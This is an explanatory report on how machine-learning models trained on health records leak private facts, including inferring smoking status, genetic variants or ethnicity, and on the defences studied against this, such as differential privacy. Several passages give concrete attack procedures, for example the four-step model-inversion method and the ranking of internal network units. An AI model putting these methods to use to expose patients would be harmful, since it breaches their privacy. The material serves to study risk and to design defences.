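An observer knows that a resident is 60, has a BMI of 30 and made two emergency visits last year, and sees the resident's score of 0.82 in a letter. Under the example classifier, a smoker with these details scores 0.82 and a non-smoker scores 0.62, so the observer learns that the resident smokes. The observer doesn't need to know the classifier's weights if a web calculator will score both cases.

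Rounding the score protects some people and not others:

| Resident | Score if a smoker | Score if not | Rounded to one decimal | Who gets a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, BMI 30, two visits | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.8 or 0.6 | Both |
| Aged 50, BMI 28, one visit | 0.574 | 0.332 | 0.6 or 0.3 | Only the smoker |
| Aged 85, BMI 35, six visits | 0.995 | 0.986 | 1.0 for both | Both |

Reporting the score to one decimal place exposes the first two residents but hides the third resident's smoking, because scores bunch together near 1. If the service reveals only whether it phoned, the first resident is also safe, but a relative who knows the second resident's other three facts can tell from the call that this person smokes.

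The observer is less certain when two fields are unknown. If the number of visits is also secret, a score of 0.82 could belong to a smoker with two visits or a non-smoker with four. Suppose 15% of similar people smoke and, among smokers and non-smokers alike, 20% have two visits and 5% have four. The chance that a similar person is a smoker with two visits is then 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the chance of a non-smoker with four is 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425. Given the score, the chance that this person smokes is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.0425), or 41%, up from 15% before the observer saw it.

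### Why a membership attack rarely fills in the blank

An attacker who hasn't seen the score may know the outcome instead, for example that the 60-year-old was admitted to hospital. One method, based on membership inference, is to complete the record with each of the two possible values of the private fact, run the model on both versions, and pick the one with the lower loss, on the assumption that the model trained on it.

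In the example classifier, an admitted patient's record has a loss of 0.20 if it lists the patient as a smoker and 0.47 if it lists them as a non-smoker. The attacker would therefore guess that every admitted patient smokes, including patients whose records were not used to train the model. The guess relies entirely on smokers being more likely to be admitted.

To detect a trace of the real record, the attacker would have to distinguish that record from a false one that differs in a single field. In *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models*, Zhao and Bhaskar (2019) found this very difficult. On a dataset of people's locations with 467 yes-or-no fields, their membership attack had an AUC of 0.872. When they compared training records with near-copies that differed in only a few fields, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. They also hid 15 fields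 and chose the combination of values that made the model most confident. On average, about 6.5 of the 15 values were wrong, compared with 7.5 for random guessing.

Zhao and Bhaskar used a simple attack based only on the model's highest confidence value, without the known outcome. An attack calibrated to each record might do better, particularly for the unusual patients whom Knolle and colleagues found most exposed to membership inference.

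### Guessing genes from a drug dose

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "model inversion" for using a model backwards to predict its inputs. They studied warfarin, the blood-clot drug whose dosing models were also used in the poisoning experiments. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose a patient needs. Researchers had published models that predict the dose from these genes and other patient information, but had usually kept the patients' records private.

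The attacker in this study has the model, the patient's real long-term dose, and some background facts such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each value of each field is and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attack has four steps:

1. List every possible version of the patient's record that fits the known facts.
2. Run the model on each version to get a predicted dose.
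3. Weight each version by how common its values are and by how likely the real dose is, given the predicted one.
4. Add up the weights for each genetic variant and choose the variant with the highest total.

In symbols, the total for a variant t is

Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

where the sum covers every version x that contains t. The patient's real dose is y, the model's prediction is f(x), π gives the likelihood of one given the other, and each p is the frequency of one value.

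Suppose a patient takes 20 mg a week and the model predicts 42, 32 or 22 mg depending on which of three VKORC1 variants the patient has. The variants occur in 40%, 35% and 25% of people, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The prediction for the third variant is closest to the real dose, so the probability that the patient has that variant rises from 25% to 54%.

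Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear regression on data from 2,644 patients, then attacked it to infer their genetic variants. The attack identified the VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model they trained specifically to predict the variant was only about five percentage points more accurate. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time.

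A follow-up, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, extended the approach to models that return confidence values. The term "model inversion" now also covers attempts to recover a face from a face-recognition model, which is a different problem from inferring one field of a patient's record.

### Could the attacker have guessed without the model?

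The attack by Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) was right 58% of the time for patients whose records had trained the model, and only three percentage points less accurate for 853 patients whose records had not. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis (2025) argues that privacy loss should be measured by this difference, which makes it 3 points instead of 22, and that Fredrikson and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion about the model's risk.

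That correction is right about the training patients, who gave up little extra privacy by taking part. It doesn't settle whether publishing the model harmed warfarin patients in general, because the attacker in both tests had the model. Testing that would require comparing the attack with the best guess of someone who has the same background knowledge but no model. The model probably added little here, because more than 50 papers had tried to predict warfarin doses from these genes by early 2013, so an attacker could have learned the pattern elsewhere.

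Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, made this comparison for several published attacks. Imputation is the statistical practice of filling in missing values from known ones. Their main test used a larger version of the Texas hospital dataset from the early membership attacks, with ten fields per record. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records to predict each patient's procedure, then tried to infer whether patients were Hispanic; 28% of them were.

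Always answering "not Hispanic" was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. Three attacks that used the model's answers were right only 58–64% of the time. A fourth was right 74% of the time, but it combined the model's answers with imputation, which accounted for most of its accuracy.

Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether any attack was reliable for a few people by asking each attacker to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of those 100 were Hispanic, according to how many similar records the attacker already had. The attacks in the last two columns also used those records for imputation.

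| Records the attacker already had | Imputation only | With the model's answers | With the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained almost nothing from the model. With 50 records, imputation found fewer patients than the 28 that random picking would find, and the 33 in the middle column is only five more than random. The model's answers alone were no better than random picks.

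The white-box attack in the last column is more worrying. The attacker finds the ten units inside the neural network whose activity is most closely related to Hispanic ethnicity, then ranks patients by the activity of those units. This let an attacker with very little data do nearly as well as one with thousands of records. A service that lets people download its model gives them the access this attack requires.

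Even this attack mostly revealed facts about the population rather than the training records. Jayaraman and Evans still consider it a privacy risk, because an accurate guess can harm someone whether or not their record was used to train the model. Francis treats guesses that work equally well on people outside the training data as privacy-neutral. The two positions apply to different decisions. A patient deciding whether to contribute a record should consider the extra risk from taking part, while a health service deciding whether to publish a model should also consider what the model lets people guess about everyone else.

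### Some groups are easier to read than others

The comparison with imputation can understate how much the model leaks if it assumes that attackers have good data. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, point out that real attackers rarely have records that match the training population. In one of their tests, 52% of the training records had the value the attacker was looking for. When only 10% or 20% of the attacker's own records had it, imputation did worse than attacks that used the model's outputs.

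They also show how an attacker can find the people about whom a model reveals most. The attacker submits each person's record once for every possible value of the secret field and notes how the model's confidence changes. If the confidence within a group changes a lot, and in opposite directions for people with different outcomes, the secret is closely linked to the outcome in that group, and the attacker can ignore everyone else. In the example classifier, smoking shifts the logit by 1.0 for everybody, but a more flexible model might give it far more weight in one occupation or district.

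Kabir and colleagues tested this on Adult, a standard dataset about people's incomes. The table shows how often each attacker guessed the secret field correctly:

| Who the attacker targets | Using the model's answers | Imputation, matching data | Imputation, mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70.0% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| The most exposed 10%, chosen by occupation | 81.6% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
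| The most exposed 10%, chosen by several fields | 86.7% | 77.9% | 68.7% |

The attack on the model needed no outside data about other people's private information, yet it matched or beat imputation with ideal data when it targeted only a tenth of the people. The comparison is imperfect because each attacker chose its own targets. High accuracy in a small group can also occur because most of its members have the same value. If 85% of them do, guessing that value for everyone is right 85% of the time.

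On the Texas hospital data, the attack inferred sex with 100% accuracy for the most exposed 1% of patients. Little can be concluded about real hospitals from that figure, because Kabir and colleagues had selected the records so that the link between sex and the predicted outcome was absent in some groups and strong in others. This selection created the inequality they then exploited. The Adult data are better evidence because Kabir and colleagues did not select those records in this way.

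These results are consistent with those of Jayaraman and Evans. Ethnicity has little to do with which operation a patient needs, so the answers of a model that predicts operations reveal little about ethnicity. A model's answers reveal most about facts that strongly affect its predictions, and health services choose fields such as smoking for that reason.

Francis proposes a measure that can detect attacks on small groups. It lets the attacker decline to guess about most people, then combines precision P with recall R, defined here as the share of people the attacker guesses about:

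combined score = P × (1 − (log R / log R_min)³)

R_min is the share below which precision hardly matters, and Francis suggests 0.0001. The privacy loss is then

(attack's score − baseline's score) / (1 − baseline's score)

The baseline is the best prediction possible from the original data without the target's record. Suppose this baseline is right 50% of the time about everyone, and an attack is right 90% of the time about 1% of people. The attack scores 0.79 and the baseline 0.50, so the loss is 0.58. Francis treats a loss under 0.5 as safe and would examine this case more closely.

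In tests on moderately anonymised datasets, more than a quarter of the attacks looked safe under the older approach, which ignores recall and uses a weaker baseline, but risky under this one. However, the formula's constants and the threshold of 0.5 are judgements about what attackers would find worthwhile. An attack that works on one person in a thousand barely affects the score, even though it exposes that person's private information.

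### What published counts give away

A health agency can reveal a private fact without publishing a model. Suppose it reports that a village has seven smokers, six of them under 60. If only one resident is 60 or over, that resident must be the seventh smoker.

*DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) automates this kind of reasoning. The attacker knows everything about the target except one secret, and knows that nobody else in the data has the same combination of known facts. In the first stage, software searches for a set of records that agrees with all the published counts. It then searches for another such set in which the target's secret has a different value. If none exists, the first value must be correct.

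When both values of the target's secret are possible, the second stage estimates which is more likely. The attacker creates 20,000 imitation datasets from similar people, gives everyone a random secret, and calculates the same counts for each dataset. The attacker then trains a logistic regression to predict the target's secret from those counts.

Mao and colleagues tested the attack on US census data, using groups of about 450 people and one count for every four people. The secret was whether each person was Hispanic. Before calculating the counts, they replaced everyone's real answer with the result of a coin toss. This removed any link between ethnicity and the known facts, so imputation would be right only half the time and any accuracy above that had to come from the counts.

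The attack had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 14% of the people with the secret value. These figures fell to 0.67 and 6% when people whose secret value could be deduced with certainty from the counts were left out. The attack was weaker on another census dataset with less detailed counts. The same reasoning applies to the health statistics that agencies publish by age, sex and district, but the test used exact counts and assumed an attacker who knew a great deal.

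A dispute over the 2010 US census shows why researchers need to compare an attack with ordinary guessing. According to Francis, who took part in it, Abowd reported in 2019 that an attack on the published tables could correctly reconstruct records for 46% of the population and identify 17%. Ruggles and Van Riper then got similar reconstructions by assigning characteristics at random from national statistics. Francis showed that an even simpler method, assuming that everyone on a census block belongs to the block's largest group, predicted race and ethnicity better than the attack did.

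In 2023, Abowd and colleagues published a revised analysis that excluded the people for whom this rule works. The original figures had greatly exaggerated the danger, but the attack could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the 2010 US population. That was more than 900,000 people, all of them in a minority where they lived.

### Synthetic health records

Some institutions share synthetic data instead of real records. They fit a model to the real data and use it to generate artificial patient records with similar statistics. No row has to belong to a real person, but accurate statistics can expose people in the same way that published counts can.

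Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, turned this into an attack. The attacker knows every field except the secret for all the people in the original data. From the synthetic records, the attacker calculates many statistics that involve the secret, such as the share of married, employed people who are women. The attack then finds values t₁ to tₙ between 0 and 1, one for each real person, that

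minimise Σ |statistic from the synthetic data − same statistic if the secrets were t₁ … tₙ|

The attacker guesses the secret by rounding the target's value to 0 or 1. The researchers tried this on samples of 1,000 records from US census data and from calls to the San Francisco fire department. As in the test of published counts, they randomised the target's secret so that a guess based on population patterns would be right half the time.

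The number of synthetic records made a large difference. Against a generator called RAP, which is designed to reproduce such statistics closely, the attack had these success rates:

| Synthetic records released | Census data | Fire department data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

Each extra record reduces the random error in the statistics, for researchers and attackers alike. A privacy test on a small sample is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a much larger release. Another generator, CTGAN, kept the attack close to 50% at every size, but its data were too inaccurate for most research.

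The attacker in this experiment needs almost the whole dataset, which few outsiders would have. A national agency should still consider this attack, since an insurer or another government department might hold most of the same fields.

Tests on real patients' records have been more reassuring. In *A Multifaceted Benchmarking of Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Models* (2022), Yan, Yan and colleagues compared generators of synthetic records using data from 188,743 patients in Washington State and 20,499 COVID-19 patients in Tennessee. They simulated an attacker who knew a patient's demographics and some medical facts and tried to infer the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest risk for any generator was 0.152, lower than the risk from sharing the real data.

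Yan and colleagues call this risk low because it falls in the bottom third of the scale, an arbitrary cutoff. The score is an average, so a few patients could be at much greater risk. It also counts correct guesses based on population patterns, so it could overstate the risk to individuals. Yan and colleagues did not use the reconstruction attack, which came later. As in the experiments with RAP, the generator with the highest privacy risk also produced some of the most useful data.

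### Facts about a whole community

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a fact about the training population as a whole rather than about any particular person. For example, the attacker might try to learn how many of the patients came from an addiction clinic, even if the model was never meant to reveal this.

An attacker could adapt the reference models from membership inference. The attacker would train half of them on invented datasets in which 10% of patients came from the clinic, and half on datasets in which 30% did. They would then give every model the same inputs, train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs, and apply it to the real model. This doesn't require anyone's real record, but the invented datasets have to resemble the real one closely. Otherwise the attacker may mistake some other difference for a difference in the clinic's share of patients.

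Sometimes ordinary queries are enough. Suppose the health service adds a field for district to the example classifier. An outsider submits the 45-year-old non-smoker twice, changing only the district, and gets scores of 0.16 and 0.30. The logits differ by about 0.8, so the model's estimated odds of admission are about 2.2 times as high in the second district as in the first for otherwise identical people. Here the outsider has learned something the model was built to estimate, and a public health agency might publish the same finding.

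The finding can still do harm. An insurer might raise prices in the second district, or employers might avoid applicants who live there. If the hidden fact were a high rate of HIV or addiction, everyone in the community could face suspicion, including healthy people and people whose records the service never used. Removing one resident's record would change almost nothing, because the fact concerns thousands of people.

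There is little evidence about this risk. Jayaraman and Evans list property inference among the known attacks on models but test only guesses about individuals. However, their white-box results show that a hospital model can contain information about ethnicity that has little to do with its purpose. Whether an outsider could infer a private fact about a community from a real public health model would depend on how much that community differs from its neighbours and how many queries the service allows.

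## Which defences limit what a model reveals about people?

Differential privacy is the only widely used defence that puts a mathematical limit on how well anyone can tell whether a person's record was used to train a model. The limit is too loose to offer much protection unless training adds a lot of noise, which can make a model trained on a few thousand people too inaccurate to be useful. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a person's own risk score from revealing that they smoke. Simpler models, coarser outputs and tighter access usually reduce accuracy less, but they don't guarantee such a limit.

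### A limit on one record's influence

Differential privacy applies to computations that involve chance, such as publishing a count with a random error or training a model with random noise. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition. A computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of results O,

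Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. With ε at 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and with ε at 1, about 2.7 times. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend a δ of at most 1/n, where n is the number of records. Even 1/n is a loose limit, because a program that prints one randomly chosen patient's whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

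Suppose a health agency wants to publish the number of smokers in a village, and the true number is seven. One resident can change this count by at most 1, so the agency can protect everyone by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. When ε is 1, the noisy count is within 1 of the true count about 63% of the time. An error of that size matters in a village with seven smokers but not in a city with 70,000.

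### Private training, step by step

The usual way to train a model privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, calculate the gradient, which shows how that record would change the weights.
3. Clip the gradient: if its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to C.
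4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to the total for each weight, and divide by the batch size.
5. Adjust the weights, add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

In symbols, the third step replaces a gradient g with

g × min(1, C / length of g)

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) used a clipping limit of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 1.5. With these settings and a batch of 100, one record can move the average for any weight by at most 0.01, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.015. The noise therefore masks any one patient's effect. The model can still learn common patterns, because 100 records that all push in the same direction can move the average by up to 1. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients most,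 and these often belong to patients the model predicts badly, such as a 22-year-old with nine emergency visits.

Adding up the ε of every training step is the simplest way to measure total privacy loss, but it greatly overstates it. Under better methods, called privacy accountants, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps about double it. The total also depends on how often training uses each record. A batch of 100 includes any given record one time in ten if the dataset has 1,000 records, but one time in 10,000 if it has a million. Training on a larger dataset can therefore reach the same ε with less noise.

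Once training ends, people can query the model as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the model's answers depend on the training records only through the weights, which the guarantee already covers. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this correctly in their account of the theory, but contradict it in their discussion by treating every query to a finished model as a further loss of privacy. Privacy loss does increase if a health service retrains on the same records or answers queries from the raw data.

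### What epsilon allows an attacker

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let O be all the models that would make the attacker answer "member". If the target's record was in the training data, the probability of that answer is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for every possible attack, even by someone who can see all the weights and already has everyone else's records. The table assumes that δ is negligible. Its last column uses the fact that an attack can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε.

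| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest chance of membership after the attack, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 5 | 15% | 94% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.7% |

For an ε of 8, the formula limits the true positive rate to 298%, which is meaningless because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, but that still allows a true positive rate of 99.97%.

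In the earlier example, the unprotected patient with an AUC of 0.92 faced a TPR of 14% at this false positive rate. An ε of 3 would rule out a TPR that high, but an ε of 5 would not. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attack is a real threat only if at least 95% of the people it flags are members. The last column shows that when one candidate in ten is a member, even an ε of 5 keeps every attacker just below that standard.

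### One patient, many records

These limits apply to a single record, but many patients contribute several. In the worst case the ε values add up, so a patient with five records and an ε of 1 for each has an overall ε of 5. The highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% then rises from 0.27% to 15%. In the mammogram data that Knolle and colleagues used in their privacy audit, 19,429 women contributed 360,159 images, an average of more than 18 each, so an ε of 1 per image would guarantee the average woman almost no privacy.

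The audit included 200 models at each privacy level, trained with differential privacy on these mammograms and on electrocardiograms. Patients' measured risk fell as ε got smaller. In most cases no patient's risk exceeded the limit for a single record, but at an ε of 1 some patients' risk did. When δ is zero, the highest possible AUC for a membership attack is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 0.73 at an ε of 1. Knolle and colleagues calculated a more exact limit for the noise they used.

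They attribute the excess to patients with several records, whom the limit was never meant to cover. The slight inflation from taking each patient's highest score may explain part of it. Either way, the guarantee should apply to each patient rather than each record. A health service can do this by clipping the combined gradient of all of a patient's records, which requires more noise for the same ε, or by keeping only one record per patient, which leaves less data.

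### What the noise costs on health data

Recent measurements of the trade-off vary widely. The one closest to public health practice is in *HIV-PrivFed*, where Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to decide whom to prioritise for HIV testing, using data on 4,716 men who have sex with men in 13 European cities. Tertulino predicted deaths in hospital using data from 466,351 admissions. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a model for detecting abnormal heart traces, and *OCT-based optic neuropathy diagnosis using explainable and privacy-preserving machine learning* (2026) describes two classifiers for optic nerve disease.

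| Task | AUC with little or no privacy | AUC with stronger privacy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV testing | 0.63–0.65 | 0.55 | 8 |
| HIV testing | 0.63–0.65 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Death in hospital | 0.898 | 0.896 | 1.2–9.1, depending on the care unit |
| Abnormal heart traces | 0.741 | 0.610 | 1 |
| Optic nerve disease | 0.901 and 0.914 | 0.876 and 0.896 | 1 |

At an ε of 4, the HIV classifier was hardly better than guessing. The higher AUCs in the first two rows came from private training with an ε between 22 and 224, which is too high to give meaningful protection. Rahman and colleagues conclude that they could not get both useful accuracy and a meaningful privacy guarantee on their data.

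Privacy protection worsened Tertulino's model in ways that the AUC barely reflects. The private model flagged more people at its chosen threshold, so it found 67% of the deaths instead of 44%, but only 14% of the people it flagged died, compared with 22% for the non-private model. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises this trade-off across all thresholds, fell from 0.255 to 0.215. Training also took 4.1 times as long.

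The stated ε is probably too low as well. Before training, the software created artificial records by blending real ones, so one patient could influence several training records. The guarantee also covers individual records rather than patients, and patients in the full dataset averaged more than two admissions each.

Other results show the same spread. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models usually performed nearly as well as normal at an ε of about 10, but often much worse at about 1. In one study of tabular data, the AUC fell from about 0.98 to 0.92 at an ε of 10 and to 0.70 at an ε of 1. According to *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (2026), a breast cancer model trained on balanced data lost no accuracy at an ε of about 1.9, while models for complex or unbalanced data lost 5–10% at similar levels. *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports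 that private training made attacks on models that forecast patients' measurements no better than guessing, but increased the forecasting error by 47%.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the data and the model. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives a rule that the loss of accuracy grows with d / (ε × n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of records. Halving ε therefore reduces accuracy about as much as halving the dataset. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* (2025), an asthma study using the large British research database UK Biobank, fits this pattern. It reports that its main model lost accuracy at an ε of 0.25, while a version with a smaller, matched sample already did so at an ε of 1. A national service that fits five weights to a million records could use strong privacy protection with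 little loss of accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on other data also helps, though mainly with images and speech.

### Small groups

When an agency publishes a rate for a group of n people with differential privacy, the added noise causes a typical error of about √2 / (ε × n). With ε at 1, this is 0.14 percentage points for the group of 1,000 residents used in earlier examples and 7 points for the group of 20. Chance variation in who is admitted adds an error of about 0.9 points in the large group and 11 in the small one, so the privacy noise matters little for the large group but is a serious problem for the small one.

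A model can do better than this because it also learns about a small group from similar people outside it. The evidence on models is mixed and thin. Only five studies in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues explicitly examined fairness between groups. In one, on speech disorders, private training disproportionately harmed some age groups. In another, on medical images, the loss depended on how hard the diagnosis was and was not correlated with group size. Some under-represented groups in that study benefited.

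*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that private training reduced membership risk in every group but made predictions less accurate. The gaps between groups often narrowed because predictions got worse for everyone. A health service that looked only at the gap could mistake this for progress, so it should also check each group's accuracy.

Private training can also leave some groups at higher risk than others. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a modified form that reduces these differences. On two image datasets, standard private training lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, and the modified form lowered it by about two more.

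### Is strong noise an unnecessary sacrifice?

Jebreel and colleagues think defences that reduce a model's accuracy are usually not worth using, because they consider the loss of accuracy a real problem and membership attacks a weak threat. They advise developers to check first whether the training data could reveal anything sensitive with certainty, and to leave the model alone if it couldn't. If it could, they recommend preventing overfitting and fixing the specific features of the data that create the risk.

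They suggest three such fixes, but each has limits for a group of patients with one disease:

- **Sampling** trains the model on only some of the people in a population. It protects only the people left out.
- **L-diversity** makes sure that records that look alike have different values for the secret. This is impossible if everyone in the data has HIV.
- **Partial synthesis** replaces unusual values with plausible artificial ones. It targets the most exposed patients, but may also remove what the model needs to learn about rare cases.

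Knolle and colleagues reply that some patients in their audit remained highly exposed even though the models had standard protections against overfitting. Differential privacy's guarantee applies to every patient, including unusual ones. Knolle and colleagues also argue that recent methods can provide strong guarantees with little loss of accuracy. But the four papers they cite for this are about images and language models, and the HIV study, published four months later, found the opposite for a small set of survey records.

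Whether adding noise to protect privacy is worthwhile depends on the dataset. A model trained on a million ordinary residents can stay accurate despite the noise, but membership of that group reveals almost nothing about a person. Membership of a small HIV cohort reveals a great deal, but with so few records the noise makes the model useless. Strong privacy is best suited to a large disease register, such as a national cancer register, where membership is sensitive and there are enough records to keep the model accurate. For a small cohort, a simple model that never leaves the institution may be better.

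### Models that memorise less

The choice of model can reduce the risk without added noise. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model to make predictions from emergency-department records. For each patient, they compared 100 models trained on the patient's earlier records with 100 that were not.

| Model | Training records whose predictions changed detectably | Later records of the same patients whose predictions changed detectably |
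|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.12% |
| Random forest | 93.53% | 2.25% |

A comparison of 200 models can detect tiny effects, so an attacker with access to only one model could not identify 93.53% of the people in a random forest's training data. Still, the gap between the models is very large, and using the simplest one may sacrifice little accuracy. In the HIV study, the best of ten conventional classifiers was statistically indistinguishable from logistic regression.

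Memorisation can also harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. Across several kinds of medical data, models were less likely to detect a new condition in a returning patient if they had trained on that patient's earlier records. Limiting what a model learns from one person might reduce this harm, a benefit that Jebreel and colleagues leave out of their argument about accuracy.

### What a person's own score still reveals

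Private training does not hide what a person's own score reveals. Even with very strong privacy, a classifier trained on a large dataset would learn that smoking adds about 1.0 to the logit, because the pattern appears in thousands of other people's records. An observer could therefore still infer from the 60-year-old's score in the earlier example that this person smokes.

To prevent this, the health service has to control who sees the score and how precise it is. Rounding hides smoking for some residents and not others, as the earlier comparison of three residents showed. It can also make membership inference less certain. Take the admitted patient whose logits average 3 for models trained on their record and 1 for other models, with a variance of 1. The table shows what an attacker could achieve with different outputs if the chance of membership was 10% beforehand:

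| What the model returns | Answer "member" if it returns | TPR | FPR | Chance that the patient is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.984 or more | 14% | 0.1% | 94% |
| Score to two decimals | 0.99 or 1.00 | 12% | 0.07% | 95% |
| Score to one decimal | 1.0 | 52% | 2.6% | 69% |
| Yes or no | Yes | 99.9% | 84% | 12% |

Rounding the model's scores to two decimal places gives almost no protection. Rounding to one decimal place prevents the most confident inferences about a person, though 69% confidence could still be enough for a blackmailer. A yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but staff who see only that answer can't tell whom to phone first. An attacker with unlimited queries could also recover some of the hidden detail by changing the other fields until the answer flips, as in evasion attacks that use only yes-or-no answers.

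### Limiting queries and access

A limit on queries makes that kind of search harder and slows down anyone who wants to test thousands of people. It does little to protect a single target, because Knolle and colleagues point out that their attack needs only one query about the target's record. The attack also compares the target with other records, but these can be other targets, so the extra queries don't look suspicious. A limit of 100 queries a day wouldn't protect the example classifier's weights either, because an attacker can work them out from five exact scores.

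Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that hospitals also require users to log in, and that they record and audit queries. These measures don't affect the model's accuracy, and they help identify a staff member who looks up a neighbour. They don't prevent someone with a valid login from making a single improper query, and they stop working once the hospital publishes the model for download.

Access control is the strongest of these measures when few people need the scores, as in north-east London, where residents never see theirs.

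### Training a model to hide an attribute

Another approach tries to remove a particular fact, such as a patient's ethnicity, from the values a neural network calculates internally. Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, did this with a model that used blood tests and vital signs to predict COVID-19 test results at Oxford hospitals. During training, three extra networks tried to predict age, gender and ethnicity from the main model's internal values. The main model learned to minimise

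loss on COVID-19 − λ × (loss on age + loss on gender + loss on ethnicity)

The minus sign rewards the main model when the other networks fail, and λ sets how much this matters. The researchers divided patients into two groups for each attribute, with ages split at 64, and measured how well an attacker could tell the groups apart:

| Attribute | AUC from the blood tests and vital signs | AUC from the ordinary model's internal values | AUC from the protected model's internal values |
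|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Gender | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Ethnicity | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The AUC for predicting COVID-19 fell only slightly, from 0.862 to 0.855. However, Rohanian and colleagues trained the attackers on the ordinary model and never retrained them on the protected one. An adaptive attacker would retrain and might find the same information stored in a different form. The AUC of 0.46 for gender is a small hint of this, because reversing every guess would raise it to 0.54.

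The defence matters only if the attacker can see the model's internal values, and an attacker who has the blood results can predict age and gender better without the model. It isn't designed to hide membership in the training data, and it suits only facts that the model doesn't need. A classifier that relies on smoking to predict admissions, for example, can't hide smoking completely without losing some accuracy.

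### Federated learning and synthetic data

Federated learning, which hospitals sometimes present as a privacy measure, keeps each hospital's records on site and so protects against a breach of a central database. But the finished model has still learned from every hospital's records. Knolle and colleagues note that federated learning gives no protection against their attacks, which target the finished model.

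The updates that hospitals send during training can leak information too. Secure aggregation lets the central server see only the sum of the updates, and encryption protects them in transit, but Rahman and colleagues stress that neither limits what the final model reveals. Only differential privacy does, and it is harder to achieve at small sites. Training uses each of their records more often, so the smallest of the 13 cities had the weakest guarantee. Federated learning can also reduce accuracy even without added noise. In Tertulino's study, the best federated model had an AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.929 for a model trained on pooled records.

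Private aggregation of teacher ensembles also keeps the data in separate parts, but it includes differential privacy. As in the voting defence against poisoning, the health service trains a separate model, or "teacher", on each part of its records. The teachers vote on the labels for a new set of people, and the service adds noise to the vote counts. It then trains a "student" model on the winning labels and releases only the student. If each patient's records are all in one part, that patient can change only one teacher's vote, which is easily hidden in a result of 35 to 15. Mohammadi and colleagues report that, when the data could be divided into separate parts, studies using this method got better results at small values of ε than those using DP-SGD.

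Synthetic records carry a privacy guarantee only if their generator was trained with differential privacy. An agency can then release as many records as it likes without weakening the guarantee. Without private training, a larger release can reveal more, as the earlier attack on synthetic census records showed. But private training makes the records less useful. In one study of health records included in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.68 at an ε of 10 and to 0.66 at an ε of 1.

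*PSyGenTAB* (2026) proposes a generator for clinical tables that limits memorisation without differential privacy, and recommends it where test results are enough reassurance. This approach may suit data shared only among approved researchers. It is riskier for a public release, because an agency can't recall the records if someone later invents a better attack.

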